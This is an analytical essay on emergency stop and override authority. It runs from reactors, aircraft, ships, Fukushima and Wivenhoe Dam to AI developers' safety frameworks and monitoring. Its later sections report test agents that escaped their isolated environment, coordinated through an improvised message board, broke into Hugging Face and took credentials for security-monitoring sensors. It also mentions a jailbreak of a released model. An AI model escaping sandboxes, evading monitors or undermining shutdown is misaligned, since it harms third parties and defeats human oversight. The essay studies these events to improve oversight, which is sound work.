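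Cullen recommended that crews lock and label isolated valves in addition to using signed permits, and that the valves stay isolated until the work was complete enough for someone to sign off the permit. He also recommended displaying permits where operators could easily see which equipment was out of service. With the locks in place, a worker in a hurry would have to remove one before repeating the mistake that the night shift made when paperwork was missing.

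When the decision to restart is reserved, slow approval makes false stops more expensive and people less willing to risk them. On Claymore, the prospect of losing several days gave the manager a reason to wait for certainty. An employer can reduce this deterrent by deciding in advance who will inspect a stopped plant and how soon they must answer. A stop caused by a faulty sensor might then last an hour, while a real leak would keep the plant shut until it was repaired.

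## Departing from orders in an emergency

Locks and permits stop a night shift from restarting a pump that has no relief valve. But in rare cases a similar rule can stop someone from preventing a disaster, and the person who sees this may have only minutes to act. Regulators of reactors, aircraft and ships have therefore created override rights, which let people on the spot depart from a rule or instruction and answer for it afterwards. These rights go further than stop-work authority because they can cover taking action as well as stopping work.

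### Three legal override rights

American reactor operators must follow their plant's licence conditions and technical specifications, which limit how they run it. Section 50.54(x) of the federal nuclear regulations lets the licensee take "reasonable action" outside those limits in an emergency. The action must be "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety", and there must be no permitted action "immediately apparent" that would give adequate or equivalent protection. Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone acts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission clarified in *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* that this is the lowest-ranking person who may approve it.

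14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*) makes the pilot in command the "final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any rule in Part 91 "to the extent required to meet that emergency".

Ships' masters get this right through their employers. In its guidelines, the UN's shipping agency, IMO (1989), recognised the master's "overriding responsibility" for safe operation and called for companies to provide matching support and authority. Four years later, the agency adopted the International Safety Management Code, in *International Management Code for the Safe Operation of Ships* (1993). *Using the Master's Overriding Authority*, by the International Group of P&I Clubs, explains that the code requires each company to establish in its safety management system that the master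 has overriding authority over safety and pollution decisions.

| | Reactor licensee | Pilot in command | Ship's master |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An emergency, an immediate need to protect the public, and no adequate permitted action in sight | An in-flight emergency that requires immediate action | Any decision about safety or pollution prevention |
| Approval | A licensed senior operator, beforehand | None | None, though the master may ask the company for help |
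| Scope | Licence conditions and technical specifications | Any rule in the same part of the regulations, as far as the emergency requires | The company's instructions and procedures |
| Reporting | Immediate notice to the NRC | A written report if the regulator asks for one | No separate report in the clause itself |

Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must also notify the controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended one. Ship masters must periodically review the safety system and report its deficiencies to managers ashore, according to MarineLink, but this is a much slower check.

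The words "immediately apparent" partly protect reactor operators from being judged in hindsight. If an engineer works out a week later that a permitted action would also have been enough, the departure can still have been lawful, because the test is what people could readily see at the time. The approval requirement adds a second opinion with little delay, since senior operators work at the plant. The NRC's newer rules for commercial reactors, in eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, keep the same test but let a "generally licensed reactor operator" give the approval at some plants.

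A licensee with more time must ask the NRC first. *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* explains that the NRC can agree temporarily not to enforce a licence condition if obeying it would cause a shutdown with no safety benefit. Another paragraph of the regulations allows departures in a national security emergency, but the government sets the objectives, so the licensee has much less to judge.

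The three rights also apply against different superiors. The nuclear rule gives its permission to the licensee, which is normally a company. It settles conflicts between the company and the regulator, but not between an operator and company managers who forbid a necessary step. The shipping code deals with that second kind of conflict, though a company can still make this right unclear in its own documents. *Job Description Master* (2025), from a ferry company, lets masters take "whatever decision they consider necessary" for safety at sea. Its next paragraph also requires them to act to protect the owners' interests, without specifying which duty comes first.

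### Seawater at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and Unit 1 lost its cooling. By the next afternoon, fire engines had pumped about 80,000 litres of fresh water into the reactor and the supply was running out. The site manager, Masao Yoshida, ordered a switch to seawater. His employer, the power company TEPCO, knew that seawater might leave the reactor inoperable (TEPCO 2011), and its president had approved the preparations. An explosion at 15:36 damaged the hoses, and crews did not start pumping seawater until 19:04.

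By then Yoshida had a legal order as well as the company's approval. The Investigation Committee's *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, part of the government inquiry's interim report, found that the industry minister, Banri Kaieda, had ordered TEPCO at about 17:55 to fill the reactor with seawater. TEPCO told the nuclear regulator within minutes that pumping had started, and the news soon reached officials in the basement of the prime minister's office, but not Kaieda or the prime minister, Naoto Kan, on the fifth floor.

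Kan had been asking whether seawater could set off the nuclear chain reaction again. The head of the Nuclear Safety Commission told him not to worry much about this. Ichiro Takekuro, a senior TEPCO engineer at the meeting, agreed that getting water in had to come first. But Takekuro knew about the damaged hoses and thought that repairs might take another hour or two, so he said there was no need to decide yet. The meeting broke up until about 19:30. (The committee called this part of its account tentative, because it had not yet interviewed Kan.)

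During the break Takekuro telephoned Yoshida with Kan's questions and learned that seawater was already being pumped in. He asked Yoshida to stop, because the prime minister's office was still discussing the injection. Yoshida consulted headquarters and a vice-president, Sakae Muto, by video link, and they told him they had to suspend pumping until Kan approved. TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance* (2011) adds that Takekuro expected to negotiate a quick approval.

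Yoshida feared that if the pumping stopped, nobody could say when it would start again. He called over the person in charge of the pumping and spoke too quietly for the microphone to pick up. He said he was about to give an order to stop, "but do not stop it". Then he gave the order loudly enough for the whole room to hear.

Seawater kept flowing, but only a few people knew. Headquarters told the government that pumping had started and then stopped. Kan gave his approval soon after the meeting resumed, still unaware that pumping had begun. At about 20:20 Yoshida staged a restart, and all the pumping before then was officially described as a test run.

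There is a strong case that Yoshida judged correctly. Kan's advisers favoured seawater, and TEPCO had already accepted the damage it might do to the reactor, so continuing added little risk. The order to stop came from people who knew less than he did and were guessing at what Kan wanted. Kaieda's order also still stood, so Yoshida disobeyed his company while doing what the minister had told it to do. According to *Nuke plant manager ignores bosses, pumps in seawater after order to halt*, a 2011 press report, Muto himself later called the decision technically appropriate.

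The benefit of Yoshida's decision is harder to show. Scientific American's *Chaos among Officials Bedeviled Japan During 2011 Tsunami Disaster* credits the seawater injections with eventually containing the accident, but they went on for far longer than the period in dispute. The pause would have lasted less than an hour, in a reactor that had lost its normal cooling more than a day earlier. Yoshida could not have known that approval would come so soon, so the shortness of the pause affects how much credit he deserves for the outcome more than whether he was right.

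The case against Yoshida concerns his deception. The Japan Times' *Disregard Tepco order, boss told plant workers* (2011) reported both praise for him and criticism that he acted unilaterally. If the reactor had begun to behave strangely at 20:00, experts in Tokyo would have tried to explain it while assuming that no seawater was going in. The site did not add boric acid, which guards against a renewed chain reaction, until about 20:45. Anyone in Tokyo who worried about that risk had no reason to press for the acid earlier.

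Yoshida had also been badly wrong about the same reactor the day before. For hours on 11 March, he and headquarters believed that Unit 1's emergency condenser was cooling it when it was not. The committee thought headquarters should have caught the mistake, because its staff could assess the information with more detachment. They missed it, but they would have had no chance of catching it if the site had been sending them false reports.

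A decision at Unit 3 on 13 March shows the danger of leaving superiors uninformed. The shift team worried that an emergency pump was about to break down, so they shut it off at about 02:42, planning to lower the reactor's pressure and switch to a weaker pump. The valve they needed would not open, probably because the batteries were too low. Within an hour the pressure had climbed to more than six times what the weaker pump could overcome, so no water could get in. The team had consulted a few colleagues in the emergency centre, but nobody told Yoshida about the plan. This was poor communication rather than deceit, but in both cases the people responsible for the whole plant misunderstood what was happening there.

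Yoshida was right to keep pumping but should have refused the order openly if he could. He might have said on the video conference that he would stop only if Kan ordered it in person. Headquarters could have replaced him or called the pumping crew directly, and a right to override orders, like the one a ship's master has, would have made both harder. Without that right, he had reason to think that deception was safer for the reactor than arguing. The Investigation Committee's *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, from its final report, found that advice from the prime minister's office influenced the site's actions when the two disagreed over Units 2 and 3, so he did not routinely defy officials in Tokyo.

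### Wivenhoe Dam

Two months earlier, engineers in Australia had faced a slower emergency with a much more detailed rulebook. Wivenhoe Dam, on the Brisbane River, stores drinking water for south-east Queensland and holds back floods. Seqwater, a public authority, owns the dam. During heavy rain, four flood engineers ran it in shifts, following a manual they had drafted. The manual's priorities, in order, were to keep the dam safe, urban areas dry and rural bridges open.

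These aims conflict. Releasing water early makes room for possible rain, but it closes bridges and may waste drinking water if the rain falls elsewhere. Holding the water back keeps the bridges open but risks a far bigger release later, perhaps when rivers below the dam are also in flood.

The engineers declared a flood event on 6 January 2011 and opened the gates the next afternoon. On the morning of 9 January they were releasing about 1,300 cubic metres a second, close to the most they could release while keeping the two main bridges open. One of the engineers, Terry Malone, warned his colleagues by email that forecast rain could bring a very large inflow over the next three days. All four conferred that afternoon and kept releases at about 1,400. At 21:00 Malone announced that they would start increasing releases at noon the next day. On 11 January the inflow peaked at more than 11,500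 cubic metres a second. The engineers had to release huge volumes to save the dam, and large parts of Brisbane and Ipswich flooded.

About 6,500 people and businesses joined a class action. The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Judgment Summary* (2019) reports that the judge found all four engineers negligent because they had not used rainfall forecasts as the manual required and had given the bridges too much weight compared with the city. He regarded these as systemic failures to apply the manual, not "reasonable mistakes made in the heat of the moment". Seqwater, SunWater and the State of Queensland, which between them employed the engineers, were all liable. SunWater and the state settled before the appeal, for A$440 million according to Green Career's *Court rejects dam appeal*.

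Seqwater won its appeal in *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021). Three judges of the New South Wales Court of Appeal disagreed with the trial judge about how to read the manual and how serious a mistake had to be for Seqwater to be liable.

The engineers had to choose a strategy by predicting how high the lake would rise. The claimants argued that they should have assumed no releases when making this prediction. On the evening of 7 January the dam could hold about 790,000 megalitres more before reaching the limit at which its own safety became the priority. Suppose forecasts pointed to an inflow of 900,000 megalitres over four days. If the engineers assumed no releases, they would predict that the lake would exceed the limit, and they would have to act at once. But releasing 1,400 cubic metres a second would remove about 480,000 megalitres in that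 time, and the lake would rise only a little over half-way to the limit. The appeal judges held that the manual did not require the no-release assumption, and most of the trial judge's findings for 6 to 9 January depended on it. They agreed with him that the engineers had to take forecasts into account, but thought the manual left room for judgment about how.

The judges also applied a Queensland law that protects public authorities. They distinguished four grades of conduct that can lead to harm: the correct course, an understandable error of judgment, something a reasonable person would not have done, and something so unreasonable that no authority in that position could consider it reasonable. Liability in ordinary negligence law begins at the third grade, but under this law Seqwater could be liable only for conduct of the fourth.

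This made a great difference to Malone. He had conceded at the trial that by 11:00 on 9 January the only reasonable decision was to increase releases, and the appeal judges thought he should have changed strategy before the afternoon meeting. But the manual put the senior engineer, Robert Ayre, in charge, and Malone had followed Ayre's strategy. The judges thought it unrealistic to expect Malone to flood the bridges on his own authority.

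The judges also treated the agreement of four experienced engineers as evidence that the conduct was not wildly unreasonable. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate opinions would be, since the engineers consulted one another and followed Ayre. The ruling did not decide whether Ayre himself had met the ordinary standard of care throughout, because he worked for SunWater, which had settled, and Seqwater could be liable only for its own two employees.

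### Hindsight and liability

The appeal judges noted that some urban flooding would have happened even if Wivenhoe had released nothing, and that every alternative plan the claimants' expert put forward also required large releases on 11 January. Nobody knew either fact on 7 January or for most of 9 January. In a summary, the trial judge attributed between 39% and 51% of the peak flow at Moggill, just upstream of the city, to the dam. The engineers were not at fault for that whole share, because a perfect operator would have caused part of it too.

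Suppose an early release costs $10m in closed bridges and lost water, and failing to release before extreme rain costs $200m. The engineer should release if the chance of extreme rain is above 10/200, or 5%. If the forecasts support a chance of only 2%, holding the water is correct, but a city will still flood after one in fifty such decisions, and that is the one a court will hear about. A judge who knows that the rain came, and concludes that the engineer should have estimated the chance at 10%, will call the decision to hold negligent.

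The trial judge knew of this danger. He accepted that an engineer who acted in good faith on a reasonable but mistaken reading of the manual might not be negligent. But he could not tell what the engineers had been thinking. They remembered little of their reasoning beyond what was in their situation reports and computer runs, and he rejected much of their testimony as self-justifying reconstruction.

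The 2019 judgment gave engineers who feared being sued over a flood a reason to release water on weak forecasts, despite the harm to bridges and the water supply. Since the 2021 judgment, the safest course for a junior engineer in Queensland has been to agree with the senior one. Another Queensland law also encourages conformity, because it protects only people who observe the manual's procedures. An engineer who rightly departs from a bad procedure could therefore be in a worse legal position than one who follows it and a flood results.

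Under the lower standard, people whose homes flooded have to bear losses that an ordinary defendant might have to pay for. A government could reduce this problem by compensating flood victims whether or not anyone was at fault, and investigating the engineers' conduct separately. Engineers would then have more reason to explain their decisions rather than defend every one.

### Making the right usable without making it a licence

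Someone deciding whether to break a rule needs to know beforehand that they have the right to do so, that it holds against their employer as well as the regulator, and that a reasonable mistake will not end their career. Of the three rights, the master's comes closest to holding against both employer and regulator. *The International Safety Management (ISM) Code* reports that the IMO has also invited governments to safeguard masters in the proper discharge of their duties. That does little to protect a master whose company can find another reason not to renew a contract, so the company needs to justify any later dismissal to somebody outside the chain of command.

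The protection should depend on reporting the departure openly. A pilot who leaves an assigned altitude has to tell air traffic control as soon as possible. Controllers can then move other aircraft out of the way, and an amended clearance puts the flight back under an agreed plan. Under such a rule, Yoshida would have been free to continue pumping but not to report falsely that he had stopped. An exception for deception would be hard to limit, because people who hide a departure believe their superiors would have made the wrong decision.

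A short record made at the time would help an honest person most. It should state what they could see, which rule they were departing from and why no permitted action seemed good enough. If they have no time to write, they can say it aloud on a recorded line. The reviewer can then judge the decision on those facts instead of the outcome. The reviewer should not be the superior whose order the person disregarded.

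Reviewers also need to examine departures that ended well. A crew that breaks a rule without causing harm may conclude that the rule doesn't matter, and no lawsuit will correct them. If the same departure keeps happening, either people are abusing the right to depart or the rule is wrong. If the rule is wrong, the regulator should change it so that crews can do the sensible thing without invoking an emergency.

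## Who can stop a model inside an AI company

Someone who wants to stop an AI model has to rely mainly on their employer's written policies, whereas a ship's master can cite an international code if the company objects to an emergency decision. AI developers have written much more about releasing models than about stopping them. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that models it was testing had broken into another company's computers. Its staff had seen signs of trouble since May and had restarted the tests twelve days before the alert that ended them.

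### Decision rights on paper

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on the safeguards, pauses or approvals that each dangerous capability requires. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results for each major model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster" a decision. The board of directors can reverse the decision.

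The company's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. Any employee may report a suspected breach of the framework, but the framework gives nobody below the chief executive or the designated deputy the power to halt training or a release on their own. If a severe risk develops quickly, the group can review it urgently while its chair coordinates with the leadership. The framework sets no default action for when the leadership can't be reached.

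The 2025 version also shifted priority from safety drills to continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming can show whether a safeguard works, but it doesn't give managers practice in deciding quickly. Lord Cullen blamed a lack of training for much of the indecision on the platforms around Piper Alpha.

If a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a level called Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model. Eleven days later it was still planning the update, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its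 safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

By then OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, though some work on Astra continued under stricter security. The pause shows that the leadership was willing to stop expensive work, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement who made the decision. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The article cautions that nothing guarantees developers will give themselves enough time in future.

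According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company, which develops the Claude models, to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 dropped this fixed trigger in February 2026. A board member contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

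Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A pause would then hurt Anthropic more and protect the public less, since a rival might do the same harm anyway. For both reasons, danger would have to be more probable before stopping seemed worthwhile.

The argument that rivals are too close to allow a pause has some force, but any developer can make it about the others. Those who would have to judge whether it holds would also lose most by pausing, and the old trigger took that judgment away from them. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. That freedom doesn't ensure a timely pause, since Claymore's manager was also free to stop pumping oil but delayed doing so.

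Under the versions of Anthropic's policy in force from October 2024 to February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together made the final decisions about capability levels and deployment. The main change in oversight since then came in April 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and appoints some of its directors, can now request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers, but neither power lets it stop a training run.

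Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer about who decides. Its February 2025 version left approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and gave three internal councils as examples, without specifying which would prevail if they disagreed. The response to a dangerous model might include pausing its deployment or development.

All three policies mostly concern planned decisions made after weeks of tests, but in an emergency, whoever is on duty may have to stop the model.

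### An evaluation of twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI compared twelve developers' written commitments in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recorded the passages and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

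Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would have reached 51%. On governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, such a company would have scored 75%, while the median was 20%. The gap between the two was the widest in the study.

Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. OpenAI's framework is clearer about who makes the final decision, because it names the chief executive. Only Anthropic had documented anything like a dedicated risk executive. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

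These scores measure written promises, so a company could score well while ignoring its own policy, or score badly despite sensible habits that it never published. The benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that it has since replaced.

The governance result is still hard to excuse. Nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks from advanced models, but companies don't need a research breakthrough to decide who may stop a training run in the middle of the night. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap is widest in governance because companies could borrow established practices from other industries.

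### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

OpenAI tests some models as agents, which use software tools and act without step-by-step instructions. In the tests that led to the incident, agents had to find and exploit software weaknesses while working on computers that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. The tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck began leaving notes for one another on a shared server and looking for answers elsewhere. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

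The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | The significance does not reach the people who later lead the July response. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a cybersecurity test whose agents are using the message board. | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
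| 5 July | The shared server has crashed. Responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it. | They take it offline, revoke the agents' credentials and begin repairs. |
| 7 July | The leaders of the response do not know about the message board. | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI has not noticed that agents are back on the internet and breaking into Hugging Face. | Nothing |
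| 19 July | Another alert points to unusual activity on the server. | Staff investigate and begin stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | Staff find evidence linking the agents to the break-in. | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and blocks the test from running at all. |

By 5 July, the team that saw the message board in May and the responders who came across it on 27 June knew about it, but the leaders of the July response did not. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes part of the incident to weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs and says it is still reviewing why those weaknesses occurred.

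The decision on 27 June came partly from misunderstanding the facts. The responders had found where the activity came from, which may have reassured them. The agents' job was also to attack software, so the test was meant to produce some suspicious activity. Staff needed a rule requiring a stop whenever agents used a forbidden channel, whatever the purpose of the test. More authority would not have helped them, because they saw no reason to stop.

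It is unclear whether the on-call staff could have ordered one. OpenAI's report describes them as advising but doesn't identify who would have decided. The company already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on critical safety incidents. But OpenAI's August report listed decision rights over misbehaving models, including who may pause or terminate their activity, as still needing clarification.

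The restart on 7 July was probably the more serious mistake. Responders had repaired the weakness they knew about but had not dealt with the agents' habit of looking for ways around restrictions. Shortly after midnight Greenwich time on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route. The night shift on Piper Alpha also restarted equipment without knowing a fact that colleagues had learned earlier. A stop on 27 June might have achieved little if OpenAI had fixed one weakness and resumed, as it did in July.

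Casar (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that the company's systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July and that tests "were allowed to continue" each time. This is a little unfair about July, when OpenAI took the server offline and made repairs before the tests continued. He also complained that OpenAI had not answered his question about who classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, and when. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the activity, a research prototype, so a process built around releases may have done little to check it.

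OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response. The notes and forbidden connections look more alarming now than they did in May, but staff did not need to foresee a break-in to justify a pause, because stopping a test causes little disruption.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's response included a new default. It introduced the rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and gave more detail in its technical report:

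1. Automated detectors examine a model's internal activity as it works. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which look at the model's written reasoning and what it has done with its tools.
2. If these find something concerning, the system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes.
3. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
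4. The people paged may end the experiment at once.
5. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The last step reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, staff could let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that nothing was wrong, and they could not have done so honestly because the agents were misusing the server.

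The word "expected" leaves some discretion. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a stricter rule under which the teams must pause immediately once the 30 minutes are up. OpenAI has also not explained what happens if the security team wants to pause but the research team is sure the alert is false. Letting any one team pause would be safer, because the research team has the most to lose from an interruption.

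The monitoring covers evaluations and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) when they involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident. It also covers all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, or $200,000 for every $1m spent running them. A company short of money or computing power would have a strong incentive to monitor less.

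OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had studied the incident closely by then, and monitors usually do better on a known failure than on a new one. The monitors also rely partly on models' written reasoning, which, as Fortune points out, does not always reflect what a model is trying to do. Before the incident, OpenAI was already monitoring many of its main training runs, but not the evaluations involved. It now aims to monitor all work in which a model is connected to tools.

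### False alarms and mistaken clearance

Staff should pause if the chance of a real breach is above the threshold introduced earlier, C/(C + H), where C is the loss from a false stop and H is the loss from missing a real breach. Suppose, for illustration, that pausing a test needlessly wastes $20,000 of computing and staff time, and that missing a real breach does $20m of harm. The threshold is then about 0.1%. If the pause interrupts a large training run and wastes $1m, the threshold rises to 4.8%.

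Most alerts will probably be false, because dangerous breaches are rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 involves a breach, the monitors catch 99% of breaches, and they raise a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless runs. A million runs would then produce 99 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Each alert would have about a 9% chance of being real, which is well above both thresholds.

People who keep getting false alarms tend to stop taking alarms seriously or switch them off. The crew of Deepwater Horizon set some gas detectors not to sound an alarm, so that people could sleep. Casar's letter refers to reports that OpenAI's monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests. He says the company had neither confirmed nor denied the reports. Automated investigators that check each concern before paging anyone should reduce false alarms, but each extra filter could also block a real alert.

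The 30-minute check creates a different danger because staff may clear a real alert by mistake. Suppose they correctly clear 900 of the 1,000 false alerts and wrongly clear 5 of the 99 real ones. More than 99% of their clearances would be right. The next table compares the check with pausing on every alert, counting only the losses from false stops and missed breaches.

| Policy | Loss if each false stop costs $20,000 | Loss if each false stop costs $1m |
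|---|---|---|
| Pause on every alert | $20m | $1,000m |
| Pause unless staff judge the alert false | $102m | $200m |

For the cheap tests, the five mistakes outweigh what the 900 correct clearances save, so staff who are right 99% of the time should not be clearing those alerts. For the expensive training runs, checking first is much better. This supports OpenAI's demand for conclusive evidence when a pause is cheap, but a single standard for every kind of work will be too strict for some of it or too lax for the rest. The comparison assumes that a missed breach does the same harm in both cases, but it might do more in a training run, where a model can get rewarded for the behaviour and learn to repeat it.

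OpenAI also needs to define "false positive" carefully. An alert traced to an approved cybersecurity test may still be valid, because the activity may have exceeded the test's limits. A responder who knows which test caused the activity may be tempted to call the alert false, as the staff on 27 June might have done.

### Who may restart

OpenAI has been less specific about restarting than about stopping. It has promised clearer rules on who can approve a restart, but its August publications describe only the conditions for one and do not name an approver. After the incident, the company reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume with restricted network access and required monitoring. It did not automatically clear even lower-risk cybersecurity tests. Its largest planned training run was to stay on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model behaved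 as intended.

These conditions are stricter than those of early July, which required only closing the known security holes. Someone must still judge whether the conditions are met. If the research team that wants the results makes that judgment, it will be in the position of Piper Alpha's night shift. The security team may be too narrow a choice, because its repairs in July were sensible but the missing information was about how the agents behaved.

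The 30-minute rule will also produce many short pauses. If restarts were slow, responders would be reluctant to order a pause, as happens at industrial plants. OpenAI therefore has to set a deadline for reviewing a pause as well as for ordering one.

### Automated shutdown

OpenAI told two House Democrats that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The company's August publications describe several projects. One would end an evaluation if the people paged did not respond within a short period. Another would let responders halt every test of a certain type across the company. The end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would not require human approval.

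The first project resembles the orders for a missile submarine in that silence from the people in charge leads to action, but here the action is a shutdown. If the staff are just asleep or their phones have failed, OpenAI loses some computing time and can run the test again, so silence is a far more acceptable trigger for a shutdown than for a launch.

The main argument for leaving people out entirely is speed. On 11 July the agents were sharing Hugging Face's live credentials with one another 29 minutes after uploading a file to the company. Under the 30-minute rule, an alert may take half an hour to arrive, and responders then have another half-hour to check it. That is fast enough if the monitors catch an early sign, as OpenAI thinks they would have, but too slow if the first sign is the break-in itself.

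In the illustrative figures above, an alert has a 9% chance of being real. If a real breach does $2m of harm an hour, waiting half an hour for a check has an expected cost of $90,000. For the cheap test, the check can save at most about $18,000, so the system should pause first and let people investigate afterwards. For the training run, the check can save up to about $910,000, which justifies waiting. Waiting is no longer justified if the run can resume within minutes of clearance, because a false stop would then waste much less than $1m.

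An automatic stop also has to reach everything it is meant to stop. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the incident, but on 29 July it found another version and shut that down too. Nobody disputed the company's authority over its own model, but it had not located every copy in use.

The agents might also interfere with the shutdown mechanism. On 19 July they obtained credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A shutdown system that relies on the network the agents have broken into could fail when it is needed, so it has to run on separate equipment that they cannot reach.

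An automated shutdown decision still depends on human judgment, because someone chooses how sensitive the detectors are, which runs they cover and who may switch them off. At a company under commercial pressure, a manager who would never overrule a responder in an emergency might approve a less sensitive setting months earlier.

### Whether staff feel free to stop a run

A responder who pauses a costly training run because of a false alarm has to explain the decision to colleagues. In the cheap-test example, the right threshold for pausing was 0.1%. If the responder fears consequences that feel as bad as losing $2m, their private threshold rises to about 9%. The rule will then not work as intended, even though nobody has changed it.

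There is little public evidence on whether OpenAI's staff feel free to order a pause. The company's account of 27 June mentions no disagreement among the responders or worry about the downsides of interrupting the test. There may have been none, or the company may have left it out.

The outside investigation of the incident does not fill this gap. OpenAI worked with two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but they assessed the models' behaviour rather than the staff's. Casar complains that the investigators had six days of supervised access and could cover only 26 June to 13 July. They therefore could not have examined why the team's observations in May went no further.

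The 30-minute rule may give responders some protection, because someone who pauses a run after an unresolved alert is doing what the company expects. If responders paused runs often and their careers did not suffer for it, that would be good evidence that the protection is real.

Turnover among senior safety staff adds to the uncertainty. In August Axios listed four recent departures, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. In a statement to TNW, the company denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders for each area of risk reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). People leave companies for many reasons, and a clear reporting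 line may be an improvement. But an on-call engineer who is unsure about an alert needs to know whom to call and whether that person will back a pause, which is harder when the people in charge have just changed.

Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and now lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, which could help someone who is uneasy but not yet ready to make an accusation. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, any employee can also raise concerns, and OpenAI promises to investigate them appropriately. These channels are useful when someone has been breaking a policy for months, but an investigation would take far too long to help a responder who has half an hour to decide.

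## When a government orders an AI model withdrawn

A government official who wants to stop a model usually knows less about it than its developer does, and has to get the developer to act. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline three days after their release.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive use.

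### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released the models on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or get past its safeguards. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, telephoned the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on Thursday to warn him. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies had also contacted senior officials by Friday morning. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little reason to raise a false alarm. The other companies are unnamed, and some may have been competitors.

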